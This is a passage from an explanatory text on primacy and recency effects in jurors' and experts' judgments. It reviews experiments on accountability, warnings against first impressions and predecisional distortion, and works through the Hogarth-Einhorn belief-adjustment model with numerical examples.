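Carbone's (2015) doctoral dissertation at Florida International University, *It Must Have Been Him*, tested whether expecting to justify a verdict would alter these shifts. The 306 student jurors first rated short descriptions of evidence, such as a polygraph test, that were not tied to any case. They then read about a murder trial with three pieces of evidence for each side. Carbone varied which side each piece favoured, so the same witness might say "I saw him do it" in one juror's version and name someone else in another's. The jurors gave a provisional leaning and rated the evidence again. After two more pieces of evidence, they reached a verdict and rated everything once more, on a scale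 from −7 (strongly implies not guilty) to 7 (strongly implies guilty).

The average ratings of the six main pieces moved apart:

| Final verdict | Before the trial | Midway | After the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 0.47 | 1.50 | 1.85 |
| Not guilty | −0.76 | −1.51 | −1.46 |

The two additional pieces of evidence, phone records and a questionable alibi, were deliberately ambiguous. Jurors who leaned towards guilt rated them 2.20 on average, and those who leaned towards innocence rated them −0.84. The jurors seemed unaware of how far their views had moved. When Carbone asked those who convicted to recall their original ratings, they gave an average of 1.66, much closer to their final ratings than to their original average of 0.47.

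Jurors in the accountable groups learned at the start that they would have to justify their decision in writing to lawyers and in person to the researcher, and they received two reminders. This made no detectable difference to the size of the shifts. Jurors with only the justification instruction convicted 39 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent in the control group. Carbone had expected accountability to make the shifts larger, because people who want to look competent would prefer a firm, consistent conclusion.

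This is evidence against a large effect of accountability, but the experiment may not have tested it under the best conditions. Jurors reported feeling only slight pressure to justify themselves, averaging 1.05 on a scale from −7 to 7, although those who felt more pressure did not rate the evidence differently. The instructions suggested that jurors imagine trying to convince someone who saw the case differently, and jurors had to state a leaning halfway through. Both may have encouraged defensive bolstering instead of preemptive self-criticism.

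Carbone's main analyses also left out 46 jurors whose final verdict differed from their midway leaning. He examined them separately because people who change their minds may reason differently. But early accountability is supposed to make people more willing to abandon a first impression. If it made some jurors switch sides, leaving them out would hide part of the benefit.

Other evidence suggests that more effort would not have been enough. Carbone recounts that the legal scholar Dan Simon found coherence shifts even when he presented the task as a memory exercise and asked for no verdict, so people had no decision to justify or hurry towards. In Kennedy's terms, this looks more like a data-related bias than a way of saving effort. Simon roughly halved the shifts by asking people, near the end, to consider that the other side might be right. A specific instruction about what to consider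 can therefore help even when it comes late. However, Carbone found no benefit from asking jurors to list the flaws in each piece of evidence as they read it.

Verdicts in Carbone's study also showed recency, at least in the control group, where 73 per cent of jurors acquitted when the defence evidence came second, compared with 48 per cent when it came first. Order made no significant difference among jurors who had to justify their verdict, list flaws in the evidence, or do both. A significant effect in one group and a non-significant effect in another do not show that the groups differ, and Carbone reports no direct comparison of the order effects, so these results do not establish that accountability removed recency while leaving coherence shifts unchanged.

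That comparison would be uncertain. By a rough calculation, with about 75 jurors in each condition, the standard error of the difference between two order effects is about 16 percentage points. If order had made no difference to the jurors who only had to justify their verdict, the estimated benefit of accountability would be 25 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −6 to 56. That interval includes both a large benefit and no benefit.

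An earlier experiment by Carbone, Steve Charman and others helps explain how the verdicts could show recency while early leanings still affected how people judged the evidence. The first piece of evidence influenced how people rated later pieces, which is a primacy effect, but the last piece influenced their verdicts most. The same people can therefore show both biases. A remedy that removes recency from verdicts might leave primacy in how people judge the evidence, and an experiment that records only verdicts would not detect that primacy.

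### Accountability for the process or the outcome

What people are held accountable for may matter as well as the timing. Process accountability means having to justify how one reached a judgment, while outcome accountability means having to answer for whether it proved right. A weather forecaster who has to explain how she used the available data is accountable for process. If her boss looks only at how often it rained as predicted, she is accountable for outcome. Tetlock's jurors had to explain their verdict on a fictional suspect, so nobody could judge them on whether it was correct.

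Many psychologists have preferred process accountability because they believed that pressure to get results makes people anxious and defensive, whereas having to explain their reasoning makes them think more carefully. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (2017), tested whether process accountability makes judgments more accurate than no accountability. Participants learned to estimate how poisonous imaginary bugs were from four features, such as the length of their legs and the number of spots on their backs. They made 250 estimates and received the correct answer after each. On 20 randomly chosen occasions, participants in the accountable group had to explain an estimate well enough for someone else to reproduce it.

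In the first experiment, with 144 people, the features combined in a complicated way that made it useful to remember similar bugs. In the second, with 110 people, toxicity followed a simple weighted sum:

toxicity = 4 × feature 1 + 3 × feature 2 + 2 × feature 3 + feature 4

The researchers expected process accountability to push people towards working out rules, which would make them less accurate in the first task and more accurate in the second. Neither change in accuracy occurred. On new bugs in the second experiment, the average error was 6.2 points in the accountable group and 5.8 in the control group. The data were about 11 times as probable if accountability brought no improvement as if it did, which is reasonable evidence that it had no benefit. People became slightly less confident immediately after explaining an estimate.

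Hoffmann and colleagues point out that many earlier studies compared process accountability with outcome accountability. If process accountability does no better than no accountability, it may have seemed helpful in those studies because outcome accountability did harm. Their own task differs from a trial in ways that could also explain the result. Constant feedback already let participants correct their mistakes, and they had to make their method clear to a reader, which is easier than defending it against a critic. They also did not know which estimates they would have to explain until after making them. Since nobody argued for either side, the experiments could not reveal primacy or recency.

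Outcome accountability did better in a long forecasting tournament. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to process accountability, outcome accountability, a mixture of the two, or none. Over ten months, the forecasters could answer up to 137 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a given date, and could revise their answers. Accountable forecasters were more accurate than unaccountable ones. Those accountable for outcomes were more accurate than those accountable for process, and the gap grew over time. Forecasters accountable for process, however, shared their knowledge in ways that were more useful to others.

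Chang and colleagues had expected something like this, because someone who has to defend a method can play safe by following standard practice, while someone who has to be right has reason to look for better methods. A forecaster eventually finds out whether the missile test took place, but a judge whose verdict no one can check can be held accountable only for the process. Tetlock and Mellers note that process accountability can fail when analysts follow procedures as a ritual or spend their effort convincing superiors that they have been rigorous. They also report that accountability can worsen other biases, such as aversion to options with unknown odds.

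### From students to workplaces

Aleksovska and colleagues (2019), in *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, reviewed 266 experiments published between 1970 and 2016. Schillemans, drawing on their review, reports that 83 per cent of the research took place in laboratories and 73 per cent used student samples. The most common finding was that accountable people take longer to decide. Effects were consistently larger for students than for professionals, so experiments on students may overstate how much accountability changes professionals' judgments.

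Schillemans gives two possible reasons. Students tend to be more compliant than other participants, and professionals have training and experience that may already improve their judgment. Professionals may also be more used to being told that someone will review their work, and so take less notice of another reminder. That would be consistent with the regulators missing his accountability notice, but the students' notice also failed.

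*A Field Experiment Testing Whether Accountability Reduces Racial Gaps in Performance Evaluations* (2026) found no evidence that accountability narrowed the gap between the ratings of white employees and those of employees from racial minorities. The experiment covered 3,266 managers who rated 17,149 employees at one company. The researchers think it unlikely that a small sample or inattentive managers explain the result. Wording similar to that used with the managers did change people's decisions in an additional online experiment.

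Racial gaps in ratings are not order effects, so the result does not show that early accountability would fail to protect a juror from primacy. Managers also rate people they have worked with for months, and a gap can have causes that careful thought on the day of the rating cannot remove. However, the result shows that wording that changes answers to a hypothetical case may have no measurable effect on real decisions. Even the judges and regulators in Schillemans's experiments knew that their case was invented.

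## Instructions to withhold judgment

Accountability gives people a reason to think carefully, but they can still make up their minds early. A more direct remedy is to tell them to withhold judgment. Courts do this routinely. According to *Blindfolding the Jury to Verdict Consequences*, an article on American civil juries, judges tell jurors to listen carefully but to form no impressions about the verdict until they have heard all the testimony and the judge's instructions.

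### What withholding judgment means

A judge who tells jurors to withhold judgment might want any of three things from them:

- State no verdict. The juror tells nobody which side should win.
- Form no leaning. The juror does not favour either side, even privately.
- Keep their credence in the middle. The juror goes on treating guilt and innocence as about equally probable.

Suppose a juror in a burglary trial hears the prosecution's case and comes to think that the defendant probably did it, but tells nobody. When the defendant's brother gives him an alibi, she assumes the brother is lying. She has stated no verdict, but her credence in the defendant's guilt is well above 0.5.

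Some court rules cover only the first of these. A model instruction from the Third Circuit (2026), a US federal appeals court, forbids jurors to discuss the case with anyone, even each other, until they have heard all the evidence and retired to deliberate. The silent juror has fully obeyed this instruction. Her silence may do some good, because she has no public position to defend, but it does not help the brother get a fair hearing.

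Favouring one side partway through a trial does harm when it changes how a juror judges later testimony. A juror who puts the probability of guilt at 0.8 halfway through, but still judges the alibi exactly as she would have on the first morning, will reach the same verdict whichever order she hears the evidence in.

Keeping one's credence in the middle can even create an order effect. In the earlier example, the prosecution's evidence has a likelihood ratio of 4 and the defence's has a ratio of 1/4. A juror who stays at 0.5 during the prosecution's case and then counts the defence's evidence in full ends at 0.2. If the defence goes first, the same juror ends at 0.8. This is the most extreme recency effect possible, since the earlier evidence has no influence. The juror can avoid it only by remembering the earlier evidence and counting it at the end.

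Jurors sometimes have good reason to stay near the middle after a one-sided opening, because it is weaker evidence than it sounds. Prosecutors seldom bring a case to trial unless they can make it look strong. If they could assemble an equally impressive case against 90 per cent of the guilty people they charge and 60 per cent of the innocent ones, the likelihood ratio would be 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and a juror who started with a 0.5 probability of guilt should raise it only to 0.6. That juror is weighing the evidence correctly, rather than withholding judgment.

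### Warnings against first impressions

The psychologist Abraham Luchins ran the classic tests of such instructions with two short descriptions of a boy called Jim. In one, Jim walks to a shop with friends, chats with an acquaintance while he waits, and stops to talk to a girl he met the night before. In the other, he leaves school alone, walks on the shady side of the street, crosses over when he sees the girl coming, and has a drink by himself. Some people read only one description, and others read both as a single passage, in either order. They then judged what Jim was like.

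| What people read | Judged Jim friendly |
|---|---|
| Outgoing description only | 95% |
| Outgoing, then withdrawn | 78% |
| Withdrawn, then outgoing | 18% |
| Withdrawn description only | 3% |

Reversing the order changed the result by 60 percentage points, a far bigger primacy effect than Sullivan found with lists of traits. Many readers hardly took in the second description, although it was as long as the first and implied the opposite just as clearly.

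In *Experimental Attempts to Minimize the Impact of First Impressions* (1957), Luchins tried to reduce the primacy effect. He warned some people about the dangers of first impressions before they read two descriptions, and gave others a similar warning between the descriptions. Another group received no warning but did an unrelated task, such as arithmetic, between the descriptions. A control group read both descriptions without a warning or a break.

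The warning at the start weakened primacy, but less than either interruption did. Unrelated tasks between the two descriptions shifted judgments towards recency, and the warning between them shifted judgments the furthest. People who read about the outgoing Jim and then heard that first impressions mislead gave more weight to the withdrawn Jim they read about next.

This is the reverse of Tetlock's finding that accountability helped only if people learned of it before the evidence. The two instructions probably do different things when they come late. Late accountability leaves people to work with whatever they remember, while a late warning casts doubt on the description they have just read, and the easiest way to obey is to discount it. A vague warning gives no guidance on how much to discount, and halving the weight of the earlier item produces recency, as in the table of half-strength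 judges at the start of this subject.

The unrelated tasks complicate this explanation, because people who did arithmetic had no reason to distrust the first description. A break may let the first description fade from memory, restore the reader's attention in time for the second, or make the second seem like a fresh start. Since an interruption alone moved judgments towards recency, part of the effect of the warning between the descriptions must come from the interruption, and only the rest from what the warning said.

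Readers' impressions of Jim also have no correct answer to be checked against, since a boy can be sociable in the morning and want to be alone after school. Luchins could therefore show that the warnings changed the order effect, but not that they made those impressions more accurate.

### The leaning behind the verdict

Kurt Carlson and Edward Russo, then at Cornell University, tested whether the ordinary warning to jurors to withhold judgment is enough. The American Psychological Association's *Jurors Distort Evidence to Favor Their Tentative Verdict* (2001) describes their two studies. In the first, 126 students judged a mock civil case and 122 judged a mock criminal case. In the second, the participants were 148 prospective jurors from a courthouse in Kenosha, Wisconsin.

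The students first watched a 20-minute video that Wisconsin shows to its prospective jurors, which tells them not to reach "hasty opinions or conclusions". They then read the background to the case, the opening arguments and a series of witness affidavits. As they read, they marked which side each piece of evidence favoured, which verdict they were leaning towards, and how confident they were that this verdict would eventually win. At the end, they gave a verdict without looking back.

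These answers make it possible to measure predecisional distortion. Researchers need an estimate of how the evidence looks to someone with no leaning, which they get from a control group:

distortion = participant's rating − average control rating

They count the difference as positive if it favours the side that was ahead just before the participant read the item, and negative if it favours the other side. Suppose ratings run from 1 (strongly favours the plaintiff) to 9 (strongly favours the defendant), and the control group gives an affidavit an average of 5. A juror who leans towards the defendant and rates it 6 has a distortion of +1. So does a juror who leans towards the plaintiff and rates it 4. Each person's score is their average distortion over all the affidavits, which should be about zero if their leaning has no effect on their ratings.

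Seventy-five per cent of the students and 85 per cent of the prospective jurors distorted the evidence in favour of the side that was ahead. The average distortion was about twice as large among the prospective jurors.

The percentages should be compared with 50 per cent, not with zero, because about half of the participants would have positive scores by chance even if leanings had no effect. If the scores follow a bell curve, 75 per cent above zero implies an average about 0.67 standard deviations above zero, and 85 per cent implies about 1.04. These effects are less dramatic than the percentages make them sound, but they are still substantial.

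Carlson and Russo suggest that the prospective jurors brought stronger beliefs to the case, which made them more confident in their early leanings. Distortion did increase with confidence, which suggests a vicious circle in which misreading one affidavit makes a juror more confident, and that confidence makes the juror distort the next one more.

Even without that circle, small distortions add up. Suppose a trial opens with an item that favours the prosecution by 2 to 1, continues with five items that favour neither side, and closes with one that favours the defence by 2 to 1. A juror who weighs everything correctly ends where she began, at 0.5. Now suppose that she reads every item after the opening one as 1.25 times more favourable to whichever side is ahead:

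final odds = 2 × 1.25⁵ × (1/2 × 1.25) ≈ 3.8

This is a credence of about 0.79. If the two sides are presented in the opposite order, she ends at about 0.21. Each misreading is too small for her to notice, but together they produce an order effect of 58 percentage points.

The headline of Scientific American's *Tentative Verdicts Distort Jurors' Final Decisions* overstates what the studies show. Carlson and Russo measured how people rated the evidence, and observed their leanings rather than assigning them. Someone who distrusts large companies may lean towards the plaintiff and also read each affidavit as favouring the plaintiff, even if the leaning doesn't affect the reading. Strongly held beliefs, the proposed explanation for the prospective jurors' results, could cause both.

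Better evidence comes from experiments that create the leaning, as Carlson, Meloy and Russo did by giving one brand an early lead. *Understanding pretrial publicity*, by Hope, Memon and McGeorge, reports a similar experiment with 116 students eligible for jury service. Those who saw damaging publicity about the defendant before the trial distorted the evidence more in favour of the prosecution than those who saw none, and were more likely to convict. Prior beliefs cannot easily explain a difference that depends on what the experimenters showed people.

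Carlson said in HealthDay's *I, the Jury, Could Be Biased* (2001) that even a tentative preference is enough to influence how a juror treats the information. A rule against premature verdicts therefore does not solve most of the problem, since a juror who honestly says she has not decided can still be distorting the evidence. Carlson and Russo discuss an additional pretrial instruction to avoid even a slight leaning until all the evidence and arguments are in. In their words, "any form of overall judgment should be delayed as long as possible."

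Carlson and Russo's studies do not test that instruction. All the students watched the same video, so the results show that distortion occurs despite the ordinary warning, but not whether the warning reduces it. The procedure also worked against the warning, because after telling the students not to form hasty opinions, the researchers repeatedly had them mark a leaning, which some might never have formed otherwise. Carlson and Russo base the claim that people can comply on unpublished evidence that people avoid or greatly reduce the bias once they know about it.

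A proper test would need to detect leanings without asking about them. Researchers could tell half of the participants to form no leaning, vary which side opens, and ask everyone only how strong each piece of evidence is. If leanings affect how participants judge evidence, an ambiguous affidavit in the middle of the trial should seem more favourable to whichever side opened. If the instruction works, this bias towards the opening side should be smaller among participants who received it.

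### When later evidence wins anyway

If early leanings dominated verdicts, asking people to state a leaning halfway through the evidence should strengthen primacy. Engel, Glöckner and Timme tested this in Bonn, in the two theft experiments that found recency, by asking only some participants for a provisional view of the case midway through. Asking made no detectable difference, and in both groups incriminating evidence counted for more when it came last.

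German courts require something similar in real cases. Before a criminal trial opens, the court decides from the file whether a conviction is likely, and the same judges usually go on to hear the case. The Bonn result is mildly reassuring about this practice, but the experiments could have missed a sizeable effect. The second experiment had 332 participants, or about 55 in each of the six groups (three orders, with and without a provisional view) if they were spread evenly. If their estimates of guilt had a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in the order effect would extend about 13 points either way, nearly as much as the 15-point recency effect.

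The result also provides little evidence about whether leanings matter, because the researchers varied only whether people stated a view, and those who were not asked for one may have had leanings too. Participants also did not expect to be questioned about their views, whereas the people who became more rigid after taking a stand in Tetlock's political experiment expected to defend it to someone. A provisional view may do little harm when the person who forms it will not have to defend it.

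Talking about the evidence with fellow jurors is a more public way of expressing a view, and courts have traditionally banned it partly because they fear that jurors will commit too soon. Norbert Kerr and Jiin Jung (2018) tested the ban with simulated juries. Palo Alto University's *Predeliberation Juror Discussion Leads to Bias in Jury Deliberation* summarises their conclusion that discussion during the trial can systematically bias verdicts. Discussion favoured the evidence that came later, contrary to what the traditional worry would suggest. A commentary on JD Supra concludes from this that trial lawyers should save some surprises for after the opening.

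Discussion may have worked like the arithmetic in Luchins's experiment. It interrupts the evidence, and when the trial resumes, jurors have already examined the first side's case, while the other side's is new. Jurors may also discuss the weaknesses of the early evidence together but be unable to do the same for the late evidence until they deliberate. Under either explanation, a ban on discussion could help jurors, but by preventing recency effects rather than primacy effects.

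Real trials have given less cause for concern. *Speaking rights* describes an experiment in which courts in four Arizona counties randomly assigned every civil jury trial between June 1997 and January 1998 to either allow or forbid discussion among jurors during the trial. Hannaford, Hans and Munsterman reported in 2000 that judges agreed with the juries' verdicts about equally often in both conditions. But jurors with permission could talk only in the jury room with everyone present, and some said that this kept them from discussing the evidence as often as they wanted. They were less likely to discuss it at all when the trial was short and simple. Because plaintiffs normally go first, the experiment also could not have separated a bias towards later evidence from a bias towards defendants.

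This is consistent with the finding that people distort evidence to suit their leanings. Carbone, Charman and their colleagues found both effects in the same people. If both effects commonly occur together, an instruction to form no leaning could succeed and still make verdicts worse.

For example, the recency-prone judge gives the earlier item half its proper strength. If she sees a favourable item with a true ratio of 4 and then an unfavourable one with a ratio of 1/4, she ends at odds of 2 × 1/4, or a credence of 0.33. If she also leans towards the first side, and so reads the unfavourable item as half as strong as it is, with a ratio of 1/2, she ends at odds of 2 × 1/2, or a credence of 0.5. This is the correct credence, because the two errors cancel out. Stopping her from forming a leaning removes the second error and returns her to 0.33.

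### Whether people can comply

People may not notice when they have made up their minds. In *People Use Less Information Than They Think to Make Up Their Minds* (2018), Nadav Klein and Ed O'Brien report seven studies on judgments of other people, political candidates, foods and products. Participants overestimated how much evidence they and others would examine before forming an opinion. As a result, they paid too much for extra information and worked too hard to impress people who would decide quickly.

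The studies mostly concern matters of taste and everyday impressions, where deciding early does little harm, and jurors have better reasons to wait. But jurors have no obvious way of knowing themselves better than Klein and O'Brien's participants did. A juror who promises to keep an open mind until the closing speeches is making the kind of prediction that these participants got wrong. The students who told Asch that they had waited for the whole list of traits before forming an impression may also have been mistaken.

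Compliance is also difficult because people seem to judge as they listen. Norman Anderson and Stephen Hubert showed this in 1963 by asking participants for their impressions of people described by lists of adjectives. For some lists, participants also had to recall the words. When they only had to give an impression, the early adjectives had the most influence, but when they had to recall the words, they remembered the last ones best. If people had formed their impressions at the end by thinking back over the list, the words they remembered best should have had the most influence, producing a recency effect. Anderson and Hubert concluded that people store an impression separately from the words that produced it.

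Dreben, Fiske and Hastie, in *The independence of evaluative and item information*, followed this up with descriptions of behaviour. They had 80 undergraduates read four items about each person. They varied when the students gave ratings and whether they did another task in between. Order affected impressions and recall differently here too, as we would expect if the two are stored separately.

In what psychologists call on-line judgment, a person updates an opinion with each new item and can then forget the item. In memory-based judgment, a person forms no opinion until someone asks for one, then builds it from whatever comes to mind. A juror who silently favours the prosecution during the trial is judging on-line. To obey an instruction to form no leaning, she would have to switch to memory-based judgment. Asking her for a single verdict at the end, called an end-of-sequence response, does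 not make her switch, because she can keep a running opinion throughout the trial and report only her final one.

Anderson and Hubert also eliminated primacy with an instruction that did not mention judgment. When participants knew that they would have to recall the adjectives, the later words had slightly more influence than the early ones. Anderson's explanation was that people stop listening closely once they have a rough impression, and that expecting a memory test keeps them listening to the end. The test might instead have led people to hold the words in mind and judge from memory, which would favour the last words because those were the easiest to recall. Either way, a clear task that people could carry out did more to reduce primacy than the warning at the start, in which Luchins told people what to avoid but not how to avoid it.

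A verdict reached from memory depends on what the judge still remembers. Aldrovandi, Poirier and colleagues (2011), in *Now I like it, now I don't*, questioned whether memory and judgment are independent even when people judge on-line. Their participants judged how pleasant each list of words was and then recalled the words, and the researchers varied where in the list a negative word appeared. When another activity filled the time between the list and the judgment, people were less likely to recall a negative word that had come last. For a juror who has formed no opinion, a pause of this kind could change the verdict, because the closing witness would lose the advantage of being fresh in the juror's mind. Jurors who judge from memory therefore need notes or a transcript to give the first day's evidence the same weight as the last day's.

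## Judging after each item or only at the end

Whoever runs a trial or an experiment can decide when to ask jurors for a judgment, though nobody can see whether a juror has privately begun to favour one side. Jurors can give a judgment after each item of evidence (a step-by-step response) or only once at the end. Asking after every item may keep jurors listening, but it can also lead them to give the last witness too much weight.

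A juror who must give a probability after each witness has to keep a running opinion. Researchers disagree about whether people who answer only at the end do the same or wait and weigh everything together.

### The belief-adjustment model

In their belief-adjustment model, Hogarth and Einhorn propose that people treat their current belief as an anchor and adjust it as each new item arrives. For step-by-step judgments, the model is:

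S_k = S_(k−1) + w_k × [s(x_k) − R]

The symbols have the following meanings:

- S_k is the strength of the judge's belief after item number k, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). S_(k−1) is the belief just before that item, and S_0 is the belief before any evidence.
- x_k is the item itself, and s(x_k) is the judge's rating of it.
- R is the reference point with which the judge compares that rating.
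- w_k is the adjustment weight, from 0 to 1, which controls how far the belief moves.

People can rate an item in two ways. In evaluation, they ask whether it supports or undermines the claim. Ratings run from −1 to +1 and R is 0, so supporting evidence raises the belief and contrary evidence lowers it. In estimation, they treat the item as indicating a position on the scale. Ratings run from 0 to 1, and R is the current belief. People often read restaurant reviews this way, so a three-star review lowers the opinion of a reader who expected four stars and raises that of a reader who expected two. Evaluation suits fingerprints and alibis better, because they favor one side or the other whatever the juror already thinks.

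The weight depends on the current belief and on the direction in which the item pushes it:

w_k = α × S_(k−1) if the item lowers the belief

w_k = β × (1 − S_(k−1)) if the item raises the belief

Here α and β are the judge's sensitivity to negative and positive evidence, respectively. Each ranges from 0, for someone who ignores that kind of evidence, to 1, for someone fully sensitive to it. Wang, Zhang and Johnson (2000) object in *Human Belief Revision and the Order Effect* that these two parameters describe differences between people without explaining them.

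Under this rule, a strong belief loses more to contrary evidence than a weak one does, and gains less from supporting evidence. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, call this a contrast or surprise effect. It is very different from Bayes' rule. Suppose a contrary item takes an undecided judge from 0.50 to 0.30. The same item would affect more confident judges as follows:

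| Belief before the item | Belief afterwards under Bayes' rule | Belief afterwards in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.54 |

In the model, one contrary item undoes most of the evidence behind a credence of 0.90. It should not, because a judge with good grounds for that credence has already seen a lot of supporting evidence. In *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues describe experiments designed to investigate the idea that the same contrary information has more impact on a larger anchor.

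### Why the last item wins

Take a judge with full sensitivity who starts at 0.5 and evaluates two items of equal strength, one at +0.4 and the other at −0.4. If the positive item comes first:

0.5 + (1 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.70

0.70 − 0.70 × 0.4 = 0.42

If the negative item comes first:

0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.30

0.30 + (1 − 0.30) × 0.4 = 0.58

The evidence is balanced, so the judge should finish at 0.5 in either order, but the final belief favors whichever item came last. The first item moves the belief away from the middle, so the opposing item has more room to move it back.

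For two opposing items, the size of this recency effect follows a simple formula. Let the positive item have strength a and the negative item strength b. With full sensitivity, the final beliefs are:

positive first: [S_0 + (1 − S_0) × a] × (1 − b)

negative first: S_0 × (1 − b) × (1 − a) + a

Subtracting the first line from the second leaves a × b. In the example, this is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, the gap between 0.58 and 0.42. The starting belief cancels out, so a judge who begins with a strong opinion shows the same recency effect as one who begins undecided. Two weak items with strengths of 0.1 produce a gap of 0.01, and two strong items with strengths of 0.8 produce a gap of 0.64. Lower sensitivity shrinks the gap to α × β × a × b.

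The experiments in *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (Tubbs, Gaeth and colleagues, 1993) support this part of the model. People showed recency when the evidence was inconsistent, and the effect was stronger when the items differed more in subjective value.

Under evaluation, the recency effect disappears if both items support the same side. A judge who starts at 0.5 and evaluates items of +0.4 and +0.2 ends at 0.76 in either order, after passing through 0.70 if the stronger item comes first and 0.60 if it comes last. Under estimation, order can still matter, because an item that supports the claim won't raise a belief that is already as high as the value the item points to. If the two items point to 0.9 and 0.7, the judge ends at 0.70 when the 0.9 comes first and at 0.72 when it comes last. Tubbs and his co-authors found that the difference in value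 between two items was the main influence on the size of the recency effect, whether or not the items were consistent with each other. The order effect under estimation might help explain this result, which they describe as contrary to previous theory.

Trials usually present evidence in blocks, with several items for one side followed by several for the other. In the model, a block is equivalent to one stronger item. Four items of strength 0.1 have a combined strength of 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34. If each side has four such items, the recency effect is 0.34 × 0.34, or about 0.12, even though each item alone has little effect on the judge.

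Recency can change to primacy if the judge becomes less sensitive to evidence over time. If the second of the two original items has only half its normal effect, the judge ends at 0.56 when the positive item comes first and at 0.44 when the negative item does, which is primacy. In this example, primacy appears when sensitivity to the second item falls below about 71 per cent of its original level. Hogarth and Einhorn expect sensitivity to decline in long series, as people tire or begin to feel that they have heard enough.

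Predecisional distortion would have the same effect. A judge who leans towards the first side and rates the opposing item −0.2 instead of −0.4 also ends at 0.56. A tired judge and one who misread the evidence could therefore give the same answer. The model doesn't allow for this distortion, because it assumes that an item has the same rating wherever it appears.

### Waiting until the end

For people who judge only once, the model combines all the evidence before adjusting the belief:

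S_k = S_0 + w_k × [s(x_1, ..., x_k) − R]

Here s(x_1, ..., x_k) is the judge's overall rating of all k items, and the weight depends on the starting belief. If the judge gives every item equal importance, items of +0.4 and −0.4 average to 0, so the belief stays at 0.5 in both orders and there is no order effect.

This equation predicts primacy only if we assume that early items contribute more to the overall rating. If the first item counts for three-quarters of the rating and the second for a quarter, the rating is +0.2 when the positive item comes first and −0.2 when it comes second, giving final beliefs of 0.60 and 0.40. Hogarth and Einhorn had good reason to expect primacy in simple tasks, since experiments with trait lists had found it. But different weights would produce recency just as easily, so the primacy prediction comes from those findings rather than from the equation.

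For complex tasks, they predict that people who answer only once will still update their opinion after each item, because it is hard to hold a lot of unfamiliar material in mind and combine it at the end. The first equation then applies, and the last item again has the most influence.

The full set of predictions is:

| Series | Task | Evidence | Judgment after each item | One judgment at the end |
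|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Simple | Mixed | Recency | Primacy |
| Short | Simple | All on one side | No order effect | Primacy |
| Short | Complex | Mixed | Recency | Recency |
| Short | Complex | All on one side | No order effect | No order effect |
| Long | Either | Either | Pull towards primacy | Pull towards primacy |

A short series has up to about 12 items, and a long one has 17 or more. In a simple task, an item might be a single word or number of a familiar kind, while a complex task involves a lot of information or unfamiliar material.

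The model predicts primacy when people judge only at the end and recency when they judge after each item, but only for mixed evidence in short, simple tasks. In a short but complex case with evidence on both sides, it predicts recency from both response modes, so there would be no primacy effect for judgments after each item to remedy.

Some experiments discussed earlier fit these predictions and others do not. Asch's students heard six adjectives and gave one impression, a short, simple task, and showed primacy. In the theft experiments by Engel, Glöckner and Timme, people showed recency whether or not they gave a provisional view halfway through, as the model predicts for complex material. But when Schillemans gave regulators 18 pieces of information and asked for one rating at the end, the regulators also showed recency. The model can allow for this result, because a pull towards primacy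 may be too weak to overcome the recency that complex material produces. That flexibility makes the predictions for long series hard to test.

### Tests with words, audits and aircraft

Stewart (1965) had people form impressions from lists of adjectives. Those who responded after every word showed recency, while those who responded only at the end showed primacy. This pattern matches Hogarth and Einhorn's predictions for short, simple tasks.

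Children show part of the same pattern. In *How Children Form and Update Beliefs from an Evidence Series* (Schlottmann, 2018), 80 children aged about six or nine played one of two games. Some helped Santa Claus judge how good a child in a story had been, using four cards that each showed nice or naughty behaviour. Others judged how much treasure was hidden in a city after searching four streets. The children showed strong recency when they judged after every card, but none when they saw the cards again and judged only at the end.

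The recency was also short-lived. The latest card had extra influence only temporarily, while a more stable opinion based on all the cards developed. Schlottmann notes that research on adults had found something similar. If recency also fades in adults, part of the recency in step-by-step experiments comes from asking for the final judgment immediately after the last item. A pause before the verdict might let the extra influence fade, which fits Spottswood's argument about real trials.

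Results with professionals are less consistent. Tubbs, Messier and Knechel (1990), in *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process*, ran four experiments with 251 experienced auditors and realistic case material. In two of them, the evidence was all positive or all negative, and order made no significant difference, as the model predicts. The other two used mixed evidence. In one, order mattered when the auditors responded step by step but not when they responded at the end, while in the other it mattered either way.

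The researchers interpret all these results as support for the model. But if realistic audit cases are complex, the model predicts that judging only at the end will produce recency in both experiments with mixed evidence, and it did so in only one. Classifying the other experiment's case as simple would not make its result fit the model, because the model would then predict primacy.

Recency did appear in single judgments by doctors. *Order of Information Affects Clinical Judgment* (1996) describes family physicians who read about a patient with a history of lung cancer, a brief neurological disturbance and a normal brain scan, then estimated the probability that the patient had suffered a transient ischaemic attack, a temporary interruption of blood flow to the brain. They gave lower estimates when the cancer history came at the end of the case than at the beginning, even when they made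 only one estimate. Experience did not prevent this effect.

Air-defence crews must decide from a series of clues whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile. Adelman, Tolcott and Bresnick (1993) found recency among trained air-defence personnel who gave an estimate after each piece of information, as the model predicts. But Adelman later reported, in *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing*, that experienced officers in a Patriot missile system simulator interpreted the same information differently depending on its order. They showed primacy when they could explain the latest item away, and recency when they could not.

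For instance, a crew that has seen several friendly signs might decide that an aircraft left its safe corridor to avoid a storm. An innocent explanation would be harder to find if the aircraft jammed the crew's radar. The direction of the order effect then depends on what the last item is, so it cannot be predicted from the number of items and the response mode alone. Similarly, in a trial, a vague alibi is easier to explain away than a recording of the defendant in another city.

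### Whether training removes recency

In 1993 experiments by Tubbs and colleagues, people still showed recency after training meant to help them understand the task as fully as possible and assess the pieces of evidence better. The training should have helped if people show recency because they misunderstand the task or misjudge the evidence.

Wang and colleagues tried letting people learn from their mistakes. They asked 140 undergraduates to act as the commander of a warship and judge whether aircraft were friendly. Each student received one clue about whether the aircraft was on a commercial route and another about whether it had answered a warning. Students rated the probability that the aircraft was friendly, from 0 to 100, before the first clue and after each one. During training, they could find out what the aircraft really was.

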